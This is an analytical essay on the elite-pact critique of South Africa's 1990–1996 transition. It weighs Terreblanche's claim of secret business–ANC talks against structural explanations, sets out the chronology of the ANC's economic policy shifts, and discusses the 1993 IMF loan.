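# Did South Africa trade political power for economic continuity? The elite-pact critique and its critics

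## South Africa's negotiated transition, 1990 to 1996

Between 1990 and 1996 South Africa replaced apartheid, under which a white minority governed and the law classified everyone by race, with a constitutional democracy in which every adult could vote. The old government negotiated the change while still in office and handed over power after an election, though thousands of people died in political violence during the transition. Existing owners kept the large companies, the banks and most of the commercial farmland.

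Admirers of the settlement think this continuity helped it to hold. Sampie Terreblanche, an economist at the University of Stellenbosch, and other writers on the South African left think the black majority got the vote in exchange for leaving white and corporate wealth where it was. ("Black" in this debate usually means everyone whom apartheid law did not classify as white.) To judge between these views, a reader needs to know who owned what in 1990, who negotiated, and what they agreed and when.

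### The economy at the end of apartheid

White control of the land began with conquest, and in 1913 Parliament gave it a national legal basis with the Native Land Act. Terreblanche, in *From White Supremacy and Racial Capitalism Towards a Sustainable System*, considers this the most important segregation law. It allowed white farmers to evict African sharecroppers and tenants who would not submit to full control of their labour, and it allowed the mines to recruit migrant workers from the reserves, the areas where Africans could still hold land. According to Terreblanche, more than a million African peasants had to become wage labourers. After a second act in 1936, the reserves made up about 13 percent of the country. Parliament repealed both acts in 1991, which removed the legal bar on buying land but did not change existing titles.

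Terreblanche, drawing on the historian Merle Lipton, reports that white miners earned about 12 times as much as black migrant miners in 1911 and about 21 times as much in 1971, and that real African wages in mining had not risen in those sixty years. The gap in mining pay narrowed after that, but the usual estimates still put the average African income in the early 1990s at about a tenth of the average white income. Whites made up about one-eighth of the population.

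Control of large firms was even more concentrated. *The Concentration of Economic Power in South Africa* (Trade Union Research Project, 1991) reports that six groups controlled 86.3 percent of the shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange in January 1991. Anglo American, the mining conglomerate run by the Oppenheimer family, alone controlled just under 45 percent. The other five were Rembrandt, SA Mutual, Sanlam, Liberty and Anglovaal.

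Estimates of how much of the market the largest groups controlled vary. *SA still secretive* (1995), in the Mail & Guardian, used figures from the directory McGregor's Who Owns Whom to put Anglo's share at 40.5 percent and that of the four largest groups at 76.5 percent, although the four shares in the article add up to only 72.5. The Mail & Guardian also reported that Anglo disputed another McGregor's estimate, of about 38 percent. By either estimate, Anglo controlled more than a third of the market. After the disinvestment of the 1980s, foreign control of South African shares had fallen to 1.9 percent in 1991.

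"Control" here means the power to direct a company, which costs much less than owning all of it. A parent would hold just over half of a holding company, the holding company just over half of the next firm down, and so on. The union researchers traced one such pyramid, in which the holding company Gencor Beherende owned 54 percent of the mining house Gencor, and Gencor owned 53 percent of Samancor. Gencor Beherende thus had a claim on only about 29 percent of Samancor's profits but controlled it through majority votes at both levels. The 86.3 percent figure therefore measures control and does not mean that six families owned that share of corporate South Africa. Two of the six groups, Sanlam and SA Mutual, were insurers that formally belonged to their policyholders but in practice answered to their managers.

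Few people ran South Africa's large companies, and they knew each other. Niall Reddy, a sociologist at the University of the Witwatersrand, calls the system a "Big Man" form of capitalism. In *Beyond 'white monopoly capital'* (2024), he finds that men such as Donald Gordon of Liberty and Basil Hersov of Anglovaal each sat on more than 11 boards as late as 1993, and that most of these boards existed to approve the chairman's decisions.

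In *Corporate Governance in South Africa*, Malherbe and Segal (2001) trace much of this concentration to the country's isolation. After police killed demonstrators in the township of Sharpeville in 1960, investors pulled money out of the country, and the government introduced exchange controls to keep the rest in. The mining houses were by then earning more than they could reinvest in their mines. They could not easily invest abroad, so they bought into domestic industries protected by high tariffs. Anglo American's Chairman's Fund helped pay for Malherbe and Segal's study, while the union researchers wanted a future government to curb the conglomerates. The two sources describe the same structure despite their different sympathies, which is a good reason to believe the description.

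Malherbe and Segal's figures show that output growth slowed from 5.2 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.5 percent a year in the 1980s. They also show that state companies in power, transport and other sectors held a quarter of the country's capital stock in 1990.

Many critics of the settlement use the term minerals-energy complex, or MEC, for the linked mining, energy and finance interests at the centre of the economy. Terreblanche also uses it for the corporations themselves. According to the REF, the United Kingdom's official assessment of university research, the economist Ben Fine coined the term in 1988 while working in a small team on economic policy for the ANC. He developed the idea with Zavareh Rustomjee. Rustomjee's *The political economy of the South African industrialisation* treats the complex as a "system of accumulation" in which the needs of a core of industries determine how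 the rest of the economy industrialises, and the state mediates between English-speaking and Afrikaner capital. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, says that minerals, mineral processing, metal products and energy had strong links with each other but weak links with the rest of the economy, so growth in the core did little for other industries.

Economists have disputed the minerals-energy complex (MEC) thesis from the start. By Malherbe and Segal's figures, mining produced less than a tenth of GDP in 1990 and manufacturing a quarter. Bell and Farrell (1997) objected in *The minerals-energy complex and South African industrialisation* that the MEC sectors' output shares do not support the claim that the complex made the economy more dependent on them. *The Minerals–Energy Complex in South Africa (2025)* goes further and calls the theory's empirical foundations "hollow".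 The dispute is over whether the complex steered the whole economy for a century, but the elite-pact critique does not depend on that claim. It requires only that a few groups controlled most listed companies when the talks began, and there is little disagreement about that.

### The parties and their reasons

The National Party, the party of Afrikaner nationalism, had governed South Africa since 1948. It built apartheid and used state companies to employ poor Afrikaners and create a class of Afrikaans-speaking managers. F. W. de Klerk became the party's leader and the country's president in 1989.

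The African National Congress (ANC), founded in 1912, was the largest liberation movement. The government had banned it in 1960, and its leaders were in prison, in exile or underground. It worked in alliance with the South African Communist Party (SACP) and COSATU, the main federation of black trade unions. All three drew on the Freedom Charter of 1955, which called for public ownership of the mines and banks. Multinational Monitor (1988) described Anglo American's operations as prime targets for nationalisation under a black-majority government.

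Anglo American's chairman, Gavin Relly, had already led a group of white business leaders to meet the ANC's exiled president, Oliver Tambo, in the mid-1980s. Companies were not parties to the later constitutional talks, but Malherbe and Segal note that business provided the secretariat.

The government, the ANC and business all had reasons to negotiate. *Cadres, Capitalists and Coalitions* (Van Wyk, 2009) describes the mid-1980s as a stalemate in which the National Party held power but lacked the legitimacy that the ANC had. War, sanctions and domestic unrest were a growing burden on the government. The ANC wanted democracy but could not expect to take the state by force soon. Business wanted an end to isolation and feared nationalisation.

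### From the unbanning to GEAR

Contact began well before the public talks. Van Wyk reports that officials had met Nelson Mandela, the ANC's most prominent prisoner, secretly at least 47 times by the time he met President P. W. Botha in 1989. On 2 February 1990 de Klerk, Botha's successor, announced that he was lifting the ban on the ANC, the SACP and other organisations.

Mandela left prison nine days later, on 11 February, and spoke to a large crowd in Cape Town. Mandela (1990), in *On Freedom*, said there must be "an end to white monopoly on political power" and, in the same sentence, "a fundamental restructuring of our political and economic systems" to address the inequalities of apartheid. Critics of the settlement hold it to this standard. Terreblanche opens his analysis with the passage, in slightly altered wording, and asks what became of the economic half. The standard is fair,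 because the ANC's most trusted leader set it in public at the very start, but it is also loose. Mandela did not say in the speech what restructuring the economy would involve, so supporters of nationalisation and supporters of faster growth with better schools could both claim the phrase. He also said that negotiations could not take place "above the heads or behind the backs of our people", which provides a second test, relevant to the charge of secret dealing.

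The government and the ANC first settled the conditions for talks in two bilateral agreements, the Groote Schuur Minute of May 1990 and the Pretoria Minute of August 1990. The ANC suspended its armed struggle in the Pretoria Minute. Wider negotiations opened on 20 December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). They stalled in May 1992 over how large a majority should be needed to adopt the new constitution, and the ANC withdrew in June after a massacre in the township of Boipatong.

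Mandela and de Klerk restarted negotiations with the Record of Understanding of 26 September 1992. They agreed that an elected body would write the final constitution, as the ANC had demanded, but within principles fixed beforehand, which gave the government some assurance about the result. Here too, the two largest parties settled the main question between themselves and took it to the others afterwards. Multi-party talks resumed in April 1993.

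The negotiators approved an interim constitution on 18 November 1993, and the old Parliament passed it in December. It included a bill of rights, which protected property, and 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. It also provided for a Government of National Unity for up to five years. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The multi-party Transitional Executive Council (TEC) began work in December 1993 and oversaw the government until the election. South Africa also took a loan from the International Monetary Fund that December.

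South Africans of all races voted together in a national election for the first time in late April 1994, with 27 April as the main voting day. The ANC won 62.6 percent of the vote, the National Party 20.4 percent and the Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party 10.5 percent. Mandela took office as president on 10 May, with de Klerk as one of his two deputies. The ANC could pass ordinary laws alone, but it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to adopt a constitution without other parties' support.

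The elected Constitutional Assembly adopted a final text on 8 May 1996, and the National Party announced the next day that it would leave the unity government. In September the new Constitutional Court refused to certify the text because parts of it did not comply with the 34 principles. The Assembly amended it, the court certified the new version on 4 December, and Mandela signed it on 10 December. It came into force in February 1997.

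On 14 June 1996, the government published Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR), its market-oriented economic strategy. Unlike the constitution, GEAR was cabinet policy, and a later cabinet could abandon it without amending any law. Anyone who argues that the negotiators "locked in" economic policy has to explain why ministers kept to it when they were free to change course.

### What an elite pact is

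An elite pact is an agreement among leaders of opposed groups that protects each side's core interests while the regime changes. The idea comes from research on how dictatorships end. Van Wyk takes her definition from the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who stress "mutual guarantees for the 'vital interests'" of those making the agreement. Citing Michael Burton and John Higley, she adds that such settlements are rare, tend to follow a costly and inconclusive conflict, and are undemocratic in form even when they lead to democracy.

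A constitution, unlike a pact, is public law. It binds people who never consented to it, and courts can enforce it against a government that has changed its mind. A pact lasts only while each party finds the bargain worth keeping. Some of its terms may end up in a constitution, as the property guarantee did, and others may never be written down.

A pact also differs from a coalition, in which parties share offices and govern together for a time. South Africa had a coalition too, but the National Party's departure from it in mid-1996 did not by itself change anyone's ownership of shares or property.

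The charge that ANC leaders betrayed their followers is a moral judgement, and it has to be argued separately from the claim that they made a pact. They could have made a pact that most of their voters would have approved if asked. They could also have dropped the Freedom Charter's economic promises without a pact, because they had come to think nationalisation would fail.

It is largely agreed that the political settlement of 1990 to 1994 was an elite pact, but whether there was also an economic pact is disputed. Van Wyk says there was, and lists an assurance that the ANC would not nationalise industry among the National Party's incentives. She worked from published documents, memoirs and scholarship; she planned interviews but conducted none. Levy, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *South Africa*, divide the settlement into four bargains, one of them between the overwhelmingly white economic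 elite and the new political leadership. In their account, the owners got the rule of law and protection of private property, and the new leaders got a commitment to economic transformation. This included black economic empowerment, the transfer of shares, management posts and contracts to black South Africans. But they describe the promises behind the settlement as implicit. Unlike the Record of Understanding, such promises have no date or signatories, so anyone who argues for an economic pact has to infer it from meetings, policy drafts and what the parties did next.

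## What the critics claim

Sampie Terreblanche argues that ANC leaders and big business made a private pact on economic policy between 1990 and 1993, meeting first at a mining magnate's estate and later at night in a state bank, while the constitutional negotiators worked elsewhere. Patrick Bond, Ronnie Kasrils and Moeletsi Mbeki agree with him that the vote came without a matching change in the economy. They disagree about how that happened, and Bond also disagrees about what to do next.

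### Terreblanche's account of the exchange

In *The New South Africa's original 'State Capture'*, an extract in Africa Is a Country from his book *Lost in Transformation* (2012), Terreblanche describes what he calls an elite compromise between white politicians and capitalists, led by the corporations of the minerals-energy complex; "a leadership core of the ANC"; and American and British pressure groups. He writes that Nelson Mandela and Harry Oppenheimer of Anglo American met regularly for lunch or dinner from 1990, and that the main mining and energy corporations began to meet ANC leaders at Little Brenthurst, Oppenheimer's estate. When other business leaders joined, the meetings moved to the Development Bank of Southern Africa, a state lender.

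In this account, the ANC leaders gave up comprehensive redistribution, a large transfer of income, property and opportunities to the poor. In return, members of the emerging ANC elite got "lucrative opportunities" to join the white capitalist elite and live as it did. The corporations kept their position, and the government later let them move their main stock-exchange listings to London and New York. Terreblanche also says that the Americans promised foreign investment, growth and jobs if the ANC adopted their economic model, and hinted that Washington could disrupt the economy if it refused.

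His explanation of why this ruled out redistribution is largely about the budget. The parties first provided for the old white elite and the new black one, accepted the conditions of foreign lenders, and fixed the levels of taxation and spending. After that, a comprehensive programme for the poor looked unaffordable. In SACSIS's *White South Africans Will Have to Make Some Sacrifices* (2013), an interview with a South African civil-society news service, he said the government could not tax more than about 25 or 26 percent of GDP because the credit-rating agencies would downgrade the country. He thought another four or five percent would have paid for water, sewerage and roads in the squatter camps and for better health care.

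The tax ceiling complicates Terreblanche's account, because rating agencies would punish a government for high taxes even if its leaders had never met Oppenheimer. He therefore relies on secret talks to explain how the ANC adopted its policy, and on the ordinary power of lenders and investors to explain why it could not abandon that policy later.

He also gives a chronology, which makes his argument easier to check. From February 1990 until early 1992, he writes, all the ANC's policy documents called for "growth through redistribution", the idea that raising the incomes of the poor would make the economy grow. *Ready to Govern*, the policy document of May 1992, left the phrase out. By September 1992 the corporations considered the ANC sufficiently "boxed in" on economics. The secret talks reached their climax in late 1993, when the Transitional Executive Council applied for an $850 million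 loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and accepted an accompanying statement on economic policies. Terreblanche told SACSIS that this statement was GEAR, the strategy of 1996, "in embryo form".

### How the charge hardened

Terreblanche had alleged a bargain ten years earlier, in *A History of Inequality in South Africa, 1652–2002*. The economist Brian Dollery (2003) quotes the book at length in a hostile review of the same title. According to Dollery, Terreblanche held that the ANC and the corporate sector had agreed to make high economic growth the "supreme goal" and to subordinate every other objective to it, moving the ANC away from its traditional priority of uplifting the black poor. Terreblanche called the outcome "African elite democracy cum capitalist enclavity", meaning that a black elite ran the state while a prosperous modern economy carried on without the poor. Limb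 (2006), in a friendlier review also named after the book, credited him with exposing little-known informal meetings between white big business and ANC leaders.

Terreblanche's argument thus included the private meetings from the start, but his judgment of the people who attended them changed. Terreblanche (2003), in *An incomplete transformation*, the notes of a public debate in Cape Town, described a "double negotiation process" in which the ANC, helped by local and global business, outwitted the National Party in the formal talks at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg, while business outwitted the ANC in the informal talks. He said it had been necessary to "box in" the ANC but that this "was overdone". He also refused to call the business leaders rascals. He thought they were short-sighted and believed their own myth that growth would pull black South Africans out of poverty.

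That charge is much milder than the one he later became known for. He accepted that the ANC needed to be constrained, so he objected to the terms of the pact rather than to having one. His main complaint in 2003 was that the negotiators struck no deal that addressed poverty directly. They dealt with the National Party's loss of legitimacy, business's struggle to make profits since 1974, and the ANC's shortage of money and military means, but they expected political stability and growth to take care of poverty.

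Terreblanche was less forgiving by 2012. In *Lost and found*, a review of *Lost in Transformation*, the economist Vishnu Padayachee (2013) points out that Terreblanche had described the transition as incomplete in 2002, whereas he now called it complete but wrong and dysfunctional. On the later view, a government would have to undo the transformation rather than finish it. Padayachee also reads the later book as claiming that the ANC, or sections of it, willingly took part in the compromise.

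A year later Terreblanche told SACSIS that the minerals-energy complex had "orchestrated" the whole transition. Business and the Americans, he said, could persuade the ANC, threaten it or buy it. He believed they had used at least two of these methods, though he admitted that he was speculating and that "no one can prove" the payments. He also said that the ANC "had no choice", whereas in the book he had written that false prophets deceived it.

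These accounts of the ANC are hard to reconcile. There was no need to bribe leaders who sincerely believed the promises of investment, and it is hard to blame them for choosing badly if they had no choice. Different people may have conceded for different reasons, but then a critic has to show which reason applied to whom.

### What Terreblanche saw and what he heard about

Terreblanche came to this argument from inside the Afrikaner establishment. He had been deputy chairman of the state broadcaster. According to Limb, he belonged to the National Party until 1987, then became a founding member and economic adviser of the liberal Democratic Party. His family, in Stellenbosch University's *Sampie's life & work*, describes his move from Afrikaner nationalist to ANC supporter to fierce critic of the ANC in government. His interest in poverty began in 1973, when he joined a government commission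 on the conditions of people classified as coloured under apartheid law, mostly South Africans of mixed ancestry.

Terreblanche's first-hand knowledge of secret talks comes from the years 1987 to 1989. Padayachee bases his account of them on the memoir of Willie Esterhuyse, a philosopher at Stellenbosch. In July 1987 an officer of the National Intelligence Service telephoned Esterhuyse, which led to a series of meetings in England with ANC exiles, including Thabo Mbeki, who later became president. Consolidated Goldfields, a British mining house, paid for the meetings. Esterhuyse, Terreblanche and Willie Breytenbach attended the first, in the basement of a hotel on the Thames. Terreblanche took part in the first six meetings, but the organisers left him out of the last one. He writes that senior people in the Sanlam group, one of the Afrikaner conglomerates, reportedly opposed his involvement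 because he favoured social-democratic capitalism. Padayachee also suspects that Terreblanche's economic views were the reason.

Terreblanche can therefore testify that a mining company paid for confidential talks with the ANC and that an intelligence agency started them. This makes later private meetings more believable, but he cannot testify to what happened at them. He writes that he took no part in the negotiations of 1990 to 1994, when he says the economic bargain was made. He learned of Mandela's lunches with Oppenheimer secondhand, and told SACSIS that the news made him furious.

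Padayachee infers that Terreblanche had close contacts at the Development Bank. Although he sympathises with the argument, he complains that Terreblanche holds back just when a reader expects evidence. His example is Terreblanche's claim that on 26 September 1992 business told the National Party that it could accept the "sunset clauses", temporary concessions to the old order that the ANC offered to break the deadlock. Padayachee asks what happened on that date. Mandela and de Klerk publicly signed the Record of Understanding that day. Business may have given its consent in time for the signing, or Terreblanche may have attached a private story to a well-known date, but his text does not establish which.

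### The four premises

Terreblanche's argument combines history, economics and moral judgement, and readers tend to accept or reject all of it together. It rests on four premises, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. There was a bargain. Business and ANC leaders each gave something up because the other side did. Regular dinners do not show this, because business leaders lobby politicians in most countries. If the ANC gave up nationalisation because its leaders had come to think it would fail, and business offered nothing in return, the premise is false. Dollery, for one, calls the bargain a "presumption".

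2. The bargain set economic policy. Here the order of events is the main test. The premise is in trouble if the ANC's drafts changed before the meetings could have influenced them, or if ministers wrote GEAR in answer to the economic conditions of 1996 and would have written much the same thing without any earlier promise.

3. The bargain kept existing owners in place. A large change in who owned the companies, banks and farms after 1994 would count against this. So would evidence that owners kept their property for reasons that had nothing to do with a bargain, such as their ability to move money abroad.

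4. A more redistributive settlement was available at an acceptable cost. To test this, a critic has to name a programme and estimate how investors, soldiers and civil servants would have responded to it. If every serious candidate would probably have led to war or an economic collapse that left the poor worse off, the premise fails.

The second and fourth premises are hard to reconcile. Terreblanche explains the ANC's change of mind partly by the power of business and of the United States, and the more power he gives them, the harder it is to believe that the ANC could have refused. In the 2003 debate he rejected the slogan that there is no alternative and said that there are always alternatives, but ten years later he said that the ANC had no choice. Both premises can be true only if the pressure was strong enough to explain the surrender but too weak to justify it. ANC leaders may have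 overestimated the threat, which would make the premises consistent, but the surrender would then be a misjudgement rather than a betrayal.

Dollery raises a different objection to the fourth premise. He argues that Terreblanche takes no explicit account of any trade-off between growth and redistribution, because Terreblanche treats social justice as a value in its own right. But pursuing social justice can still reduce growth even if it is valuable in itself, so a claim about "acceptable cost" needs some estimate of that reduction.

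### Bond on neoliberalism and class

Patrick Bond, a Marxist political economist, worked from 1990 to 1994 for an urban development organisation close to the ANC. In The Conversation's *Why South Africa should undo Mandela’s economic deals*, he recalls joining the new government's policy debates in mid-1994 as an editor on the Reconstruction and Development Programme, the ANC's election platform.

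In *Elite Transition*, Bond (2000) tries to explain how a popular liberation movement became a government committed to free-market principles, which he calls neoliberalism. He wants to go "beyond rhetoric about the nationalist 'sell-out'" and show what was wrong with the policies. His explanation starts with what Marxists call overaccumulation, when capitalists have built up more capital than they can invest in production at a profit. They put the surplus into lending and speculation instead, so financial markets grow. Financiers then gain influence over governments and use it to press for open markets and tight budgets. On this view, South Africa became a democracy just as international finance was at its most powerful.

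Bond cites an estimate of how long liberation movements in the region took to move from self-reliance to market reform. Zambian nationalists took 25 years, those of Mozambique and Angola 15, Zimbabweans 10, and the ANC less than five. The comparison fits a structural explanation because it suggests that something common to all these countries pushed their governments the same way. It does not explain why South Africa changed so quickly, and the particular people and meetings involved may have affected that speed.

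Bond insists that South Africa's neoliberal course was in no way predetermined and that political will could have changed it. He also says that the Reconstruction and Development Programme was feasible under the global conditions of the time. He avoids the difficulty that "no choice" creates for Terreblanche, but he has to show that financial power could have shaped policy so thoroughly and still left room for a radical programme.

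### Kasrils's confession

Ronnie Kasrils took part in the decisions he criticizes. He served on the ANC's National Executive Committee for 20 years, sat on the Central Committee of the South African Communist Party, and was intelligence minister from 2004 to 2008. In 2013 he wrote in the Guardian that the ANC's leaders had made a Faustian bargain with South African and world capital, and he explained what he meant that December in Democracy Now!'s *From Marxism to Neoliberalism* (2013).

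Kasrils says that Mandela left prison committed to the Freedom Charter's economic demands. In 1992 Mandela went to the meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, and came back saying that nationalisation would drive away the foreign investment the country needed. Kasrils adds that Mandela did not bow down to business. But Kasrils and the rest of the left, including Joe Slovo, the leading communist negotiator, went along with the change, and there was "no real debate or argument about this".

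He attributes this to fear of civil war. Undercover police and soldiers were working with right-wing extremists, and an elected government was close. "We push the economic issues onto that back burner," he says, and they stayed there until nationalisation had become unthinkable and a new class of black junior partners to big capital had appeared.

The word "pact" suggests more of a deal than Kasrils describes in the interview. He describes ANC leaders who put off one struggle to win another and then never went back to it, and he mentions no meeting at which they promised business to leave its property alone in return for something. His account is strong evidence of the absence of debate inside the ANC, because he was there and the admission does him no credit, but it is weaker evidence of what business asked for or received. He also gives the settlement's defenders one of their best arguments,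 since if civil war was a real danger in 1992, a more radical economic demand might have led to a great many deaths.

### Mbeki on co-optation

Moeletsi Mbeki, Thabo Mbeki's younger brother, published Terreblanche's *Lost in Transformation*. In his own book, *Architects of Poverty* (2009), he wrote that white "oligarchs" invented black economic empowerment (BEE) to buy off the leaders of the resistance, who appeared to be getting huge assets for free. Terreblanche borrowed the passage, and Padayachee reproduces it.

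Terreblanche treats this as the payment for which the ANC gave up redistribution. Mbeki's claim does not depend on the night meetings. If companies handed shares to politically connected people after 1994, those people acquired an interest in high share prices and secure property, so no one needed to extract a promise from them about the budget. Mbeki's version is also easier to test, because share deals leave records and such meetings seldom do. His account is weakest on motive. Companies may have wanted to buy off the new elite, but a deal that both sides sought is not simply a bribe, and ANC leaders had their own reasons to want black owners.

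### Secret bargain or structure

Terreblanche is the main proponent of the secret-bargain version, in which private talks between business and ANC leaders settled economic policy. Bond is the main proponent of the structural version, in which mobile capital, inherited institutions and class interests determined policy without a deal. Mbeki also alleges an exchange, though its terms became visible once the share deals began. Kasrils talks of a pact, but the causes he describes are fear, haste and a shift in what leaders thought possible, so he is closer to the structural version than the word "pact" suggests.

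Few critics keep strictly to one side. *Undermining liberation* (Bond, 2018), a review of *Lost in Transformation*, quotes the passage on secret negotiations with approval and ends by calling the transition a "world-historic sell-out". In 2000, Bond had wanted to get beyond that kind of language. Pambazuka News ran a version of Terreblanche's text soon after Cyril Ramaphosa became ANC president in December 2017. It opened with the "deep structural barriers" to economic justice and went straight on to the lunches with Oppenheimer.

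Rob Davies, an ANC politician who chaired Parliament's trade and industry committee, answered Terreblanche at the Cape Town debate in 2003. He gave the clearest statement of the view that structural pressures can explain the government's policies without a pact. According to the notes of Terreblanche's talk, Davies said that neoliberal influence on policy "was not about elite pacting" at the Development Bank. He pointed to world trade rules, which pressed countries to open their markets, and to investors, who took their money out of countries that were not "market friendly". In his account, the government adopted part of the market programme to attract investment, and when that failed it adopted more. Davies had an obvious interest in denying that his party had made a deal. But he conceded that about a million people in lower-skilled industries had lost their jobs, and none of the steps he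 describes requires a secret promise.

Hein Marais puts more weight on what the government did once in office. His *South Africa Pushed to the Limit* argues that many strategic choices since the early 1990s worsened the handicaps left by apartheid, and that the conglomerates active in finance were among the biggest winners. This shifts attention away from the mining houses at the centre of Terreblanche's account. A commentary in Pambazuka News is harsher on the ANC than either account. It argues that the movement was making conscious choices, rather than being outwitted, when it declined to organise popular power for deeper change before 1994 and when it governed in partnership with capital afterwards.

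If minutes from the Development Bank turned up and recorded only polite discussion, they would badly damage the secret-bargain version of the critique but not the structural one. The structural version, however, makes it harder to assign blame. If capital would have disciplined any government, the ANC's leaders look less like traitors and more like people in a weak position, unless the critic can also show, as Bond tries to, that they had room to act differently.

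### Reform capitalism or replace it

Terreblanche wanted South Africa to move from what he called Anglo-American capitalism to the social democracy of continental Europe, with private firms, a stronger state and much more redistribution. In November 1997 he proposed a wealth tax to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the public inquiry into apartheid-era abuses. He remembered the representatives of Anglo American and other companies in the audience as furious. At the Cape Town debate he also supported the idea of a basic income grant, though he had some doubts about whether it would work in South Africa.

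Bond thinks this does not address the main problem. He welcomes the wealth tax and credits Terreblanche with demanding reparations from foreign companies that profited from apartheid. But in *Book review* (Bond 2012), a shorter version of the same review, he complains that Terreblanche "refuses to tackle the ownership of the means of production" and says nothing about nationalisation just when it had returned to public debate. Bond looks forward to a "necessary transition to socialism".

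A disagreement about how capitalism works lies behind this. Terreblanche blames the economic troubles of the United States between 1968 and the early 1980s on imperial overstretch, with public commitments so large that they weakened private industry. Bond replies that falling profits in private industry came first and that neoliberal policy was a response to them. If he is right, a social-democratic government in Pretoria would have faced the same crisis and the same pressure from investors. Davies, from inside the ANC, made a related objection in 2003. He argued that social democracy adds a welfare system without changing capitalist relations of production, and that neoliberalism was gaining ground even in Europe.

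Because of this disagreement, the fourth premise means different things to different critics. Terreblanche has to show that South Africa could have afforded a wealth tax and an increase in revenue of a few percentage points of GDP. Bond's socialism would have required the state or the workers to take over large firms, which would have threatened owners far more directly. Evidence that nationalising the mines in 1994 would have driven capital out of the country would weaken Bond's case but not Terreblanche's case for a wealth tax.

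## Did secret talks or the IMF set the ANC's economic policy?

The ANC began to retreat from its redistributive economic programme in the first half of 1992, about a year and a half before the International Monetary Fund lent South Africa money in December 1993. The loan therefore cannot explain why the retreat began, although it might explain why the ANC went further. Private talks with business could have influenced the retreat from the start, because by Terreblanche's account they began in 1990. But nobody has published a record of what the two sides said in those talks, or of any promise made there.

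### The programme from 1990 to 1994

The ANC's economists based "growth through redistribution" on the view that South African factories were working below capacity because most people were too poor to buy their products. If a democratic government raised the incomes of the poor and paid for houses, clinics and electricity, factories would hire more workers to meet the demand. Critics replied that much of the new spending would go on imports and that the country would run out of foreign currency, as several Latin American countries had after trying similar policies.

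Mandela seems to have changed his mind about nationalisation before his party did. Kasrils dates the change to the Davos meeting early in 1992, and Mandela later gave his biographer Anthony Sampson much the same account.

The ANC adopted *Ready to Govern* at a conference at the end of May. Terreblanche is right that the old phrase had gone, but the change was less complete than he suggests. Although the ANC no longer promised public ownership, the text still listed nationalisation among the measures a democratic state would consider, along with joint ventures and a smaller public sector where that would be more efficient.

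Tito Mboweni, who was deputy head of the ANC's Department of Economic Policy and later governor of the Reserve Bank, also traces the ANC's commitment to cautious budgets and low inflation to *Ready to Govern*. So a fierce critic of the ANC's economic officials and one of those officials both date the change to 1992. Padayachee and Robbie van Niekerk of Rhodes University put the main turn towards the end of 1993. Within a few days that December, ANC leaders set aside the MERG programme, which their own side had commissioned, and the Transitional Executive Council approved a statement of policies for the IMF.

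Both dates may be right, since the ANC loosened its commitments in 1992 and closed off some of the remaining options in late 1993. It then fought the 1994 election on the Reconstruction and Development Programme, which promised large spending on housing and services, and two years later its ministers produced GEAR. A single explanation may not fit all of these steps.

### The evidence for the meetings

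Anglo American and the ANC were certainly in contact. Padayachee notes that after the government lifted the ban on the ANC, its National Executive Committee held its first meeting inside South Africa at Vergelegen, an Anglo-owned wine estate near Stellenbosch, where the hosts entertained the committee lavishly.

The evidence for the talks at Brenthurst and the Development Bank is much thinner, and most of it comes originally from Terreblanche. Padayachee cites him for Mandela's dinners with Oppenheimer, and Bond quotes him on the secret negotiations. The story has since appeared in many places, but these retellings add no witnesses.

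According to Padayachee's summary, the talks grew to include American and British embassy staff, the National Party, the IMF and the World Bank. Talks with so many participants would have been hard to keep secret. Diplomats and IMF officials normally report on such meetings, so if the talks took place on that scale, there should be records of them in Washington and London. The presence of the government and the lenders also suggests consultation more than a private exchange of promises between business and the ANC, though smaller groups could have bargained elsewhere.

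Padayachee faults Terreblanche for offering no proof at the decisive point, and also complains that leading ANC figures have been "very reluctant and coy" about the transition. Van Wyk met similar reluctance when she tried to arrange interviews. Some people told her that the collective, not any individual, was responsible for the ANC's coalitions. This habit of deferring to the collective would keep participants quiet whether they had struck a bargain or only sat through presentations, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

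Padayachee argues indirectly that the ANC's leaders had already settled economic policy in private, since this would explain why Trevor Manuel, who headed the Department of Economic Policy, rejected MERG's recommendations so confidently. But Manuel would have been just as confident if he had come to think the recommendations unaffordable.

When Rob Davies answered Terreblanche in 2003, he denied that any talks at the Development Bank had mattered, which is not the same as denying that they happened. The evidence most reasonably suggests that ANC leaders and business leaders met often and discussed economic policy, but whether they exchanged promises is still unknown.

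### What happened on 26 September 1992

Terreblanche's most precise claim is that business cleared the sunset clauses on 26 September 1992, the day of the Record of Understanding. The Record did not contain those clauses. Apart from the elected constitution-making body, it dealt mainly with political prisoners, the migrant workers' hostels from which much of the violence came, and the carrying of dangerous weapons.

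The ANC had not formally offered them by then. Joe Slovo set out the idea in the Communist Party's journal at about this time, and the ANC's National Executive Committee accepted a version of it only in late November. Business leaders could have heard of the proposal early and told the government that they could live with it, but they would then have cleared a concession two months before the ANC's own leadership agreed to it. That is possible, but readers would want a letter or a named witness before believing such a striking claim.

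The dates are a second problem. In Padayachee's summary, the parties reached an economic agreement by September 1992, and the ANC then put it into *Ready to Govern*, which he places late in that year. But the ANC adopted *Ready to Govern* at its conference in May, so an agreement made in September cannot explain it. Terreblanche's own chronology avoids this problem because the ANC drops its slogan before business declares itself satisfied. The talks that mattered would then have taken place between early 1990 and May 1992, but the only date Terreblanche gives for that period is the start of Mandela's meals with Oppenheimer.

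### The $850 million loan

The loan is much better documented. South Africa had been unable to borrow from the IMF for about a decade. Wood (1992), in *Engagement In South Africa*, argues that financial sanctions put pressure on the apartheid government where trade sanctions largely failed to. The Gramm Amendment of 1983, an American measure that effectively ended the country's access to the IMF, was an important part of that pressure.

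By 1993 investors were taking their money out of South Africa, and the central bank's reserves of foreign currency were low and falling. According to *Looking to the Future*, a chapter of James Boughton's official history of the IMF, treasury and central bank officials badly wanted a loan. The usual kind, a stand-by arrangement, comes with detailed policy conditions, and Boughton writes that such an arrangement would have been "unthinkable" for both sides before an election.

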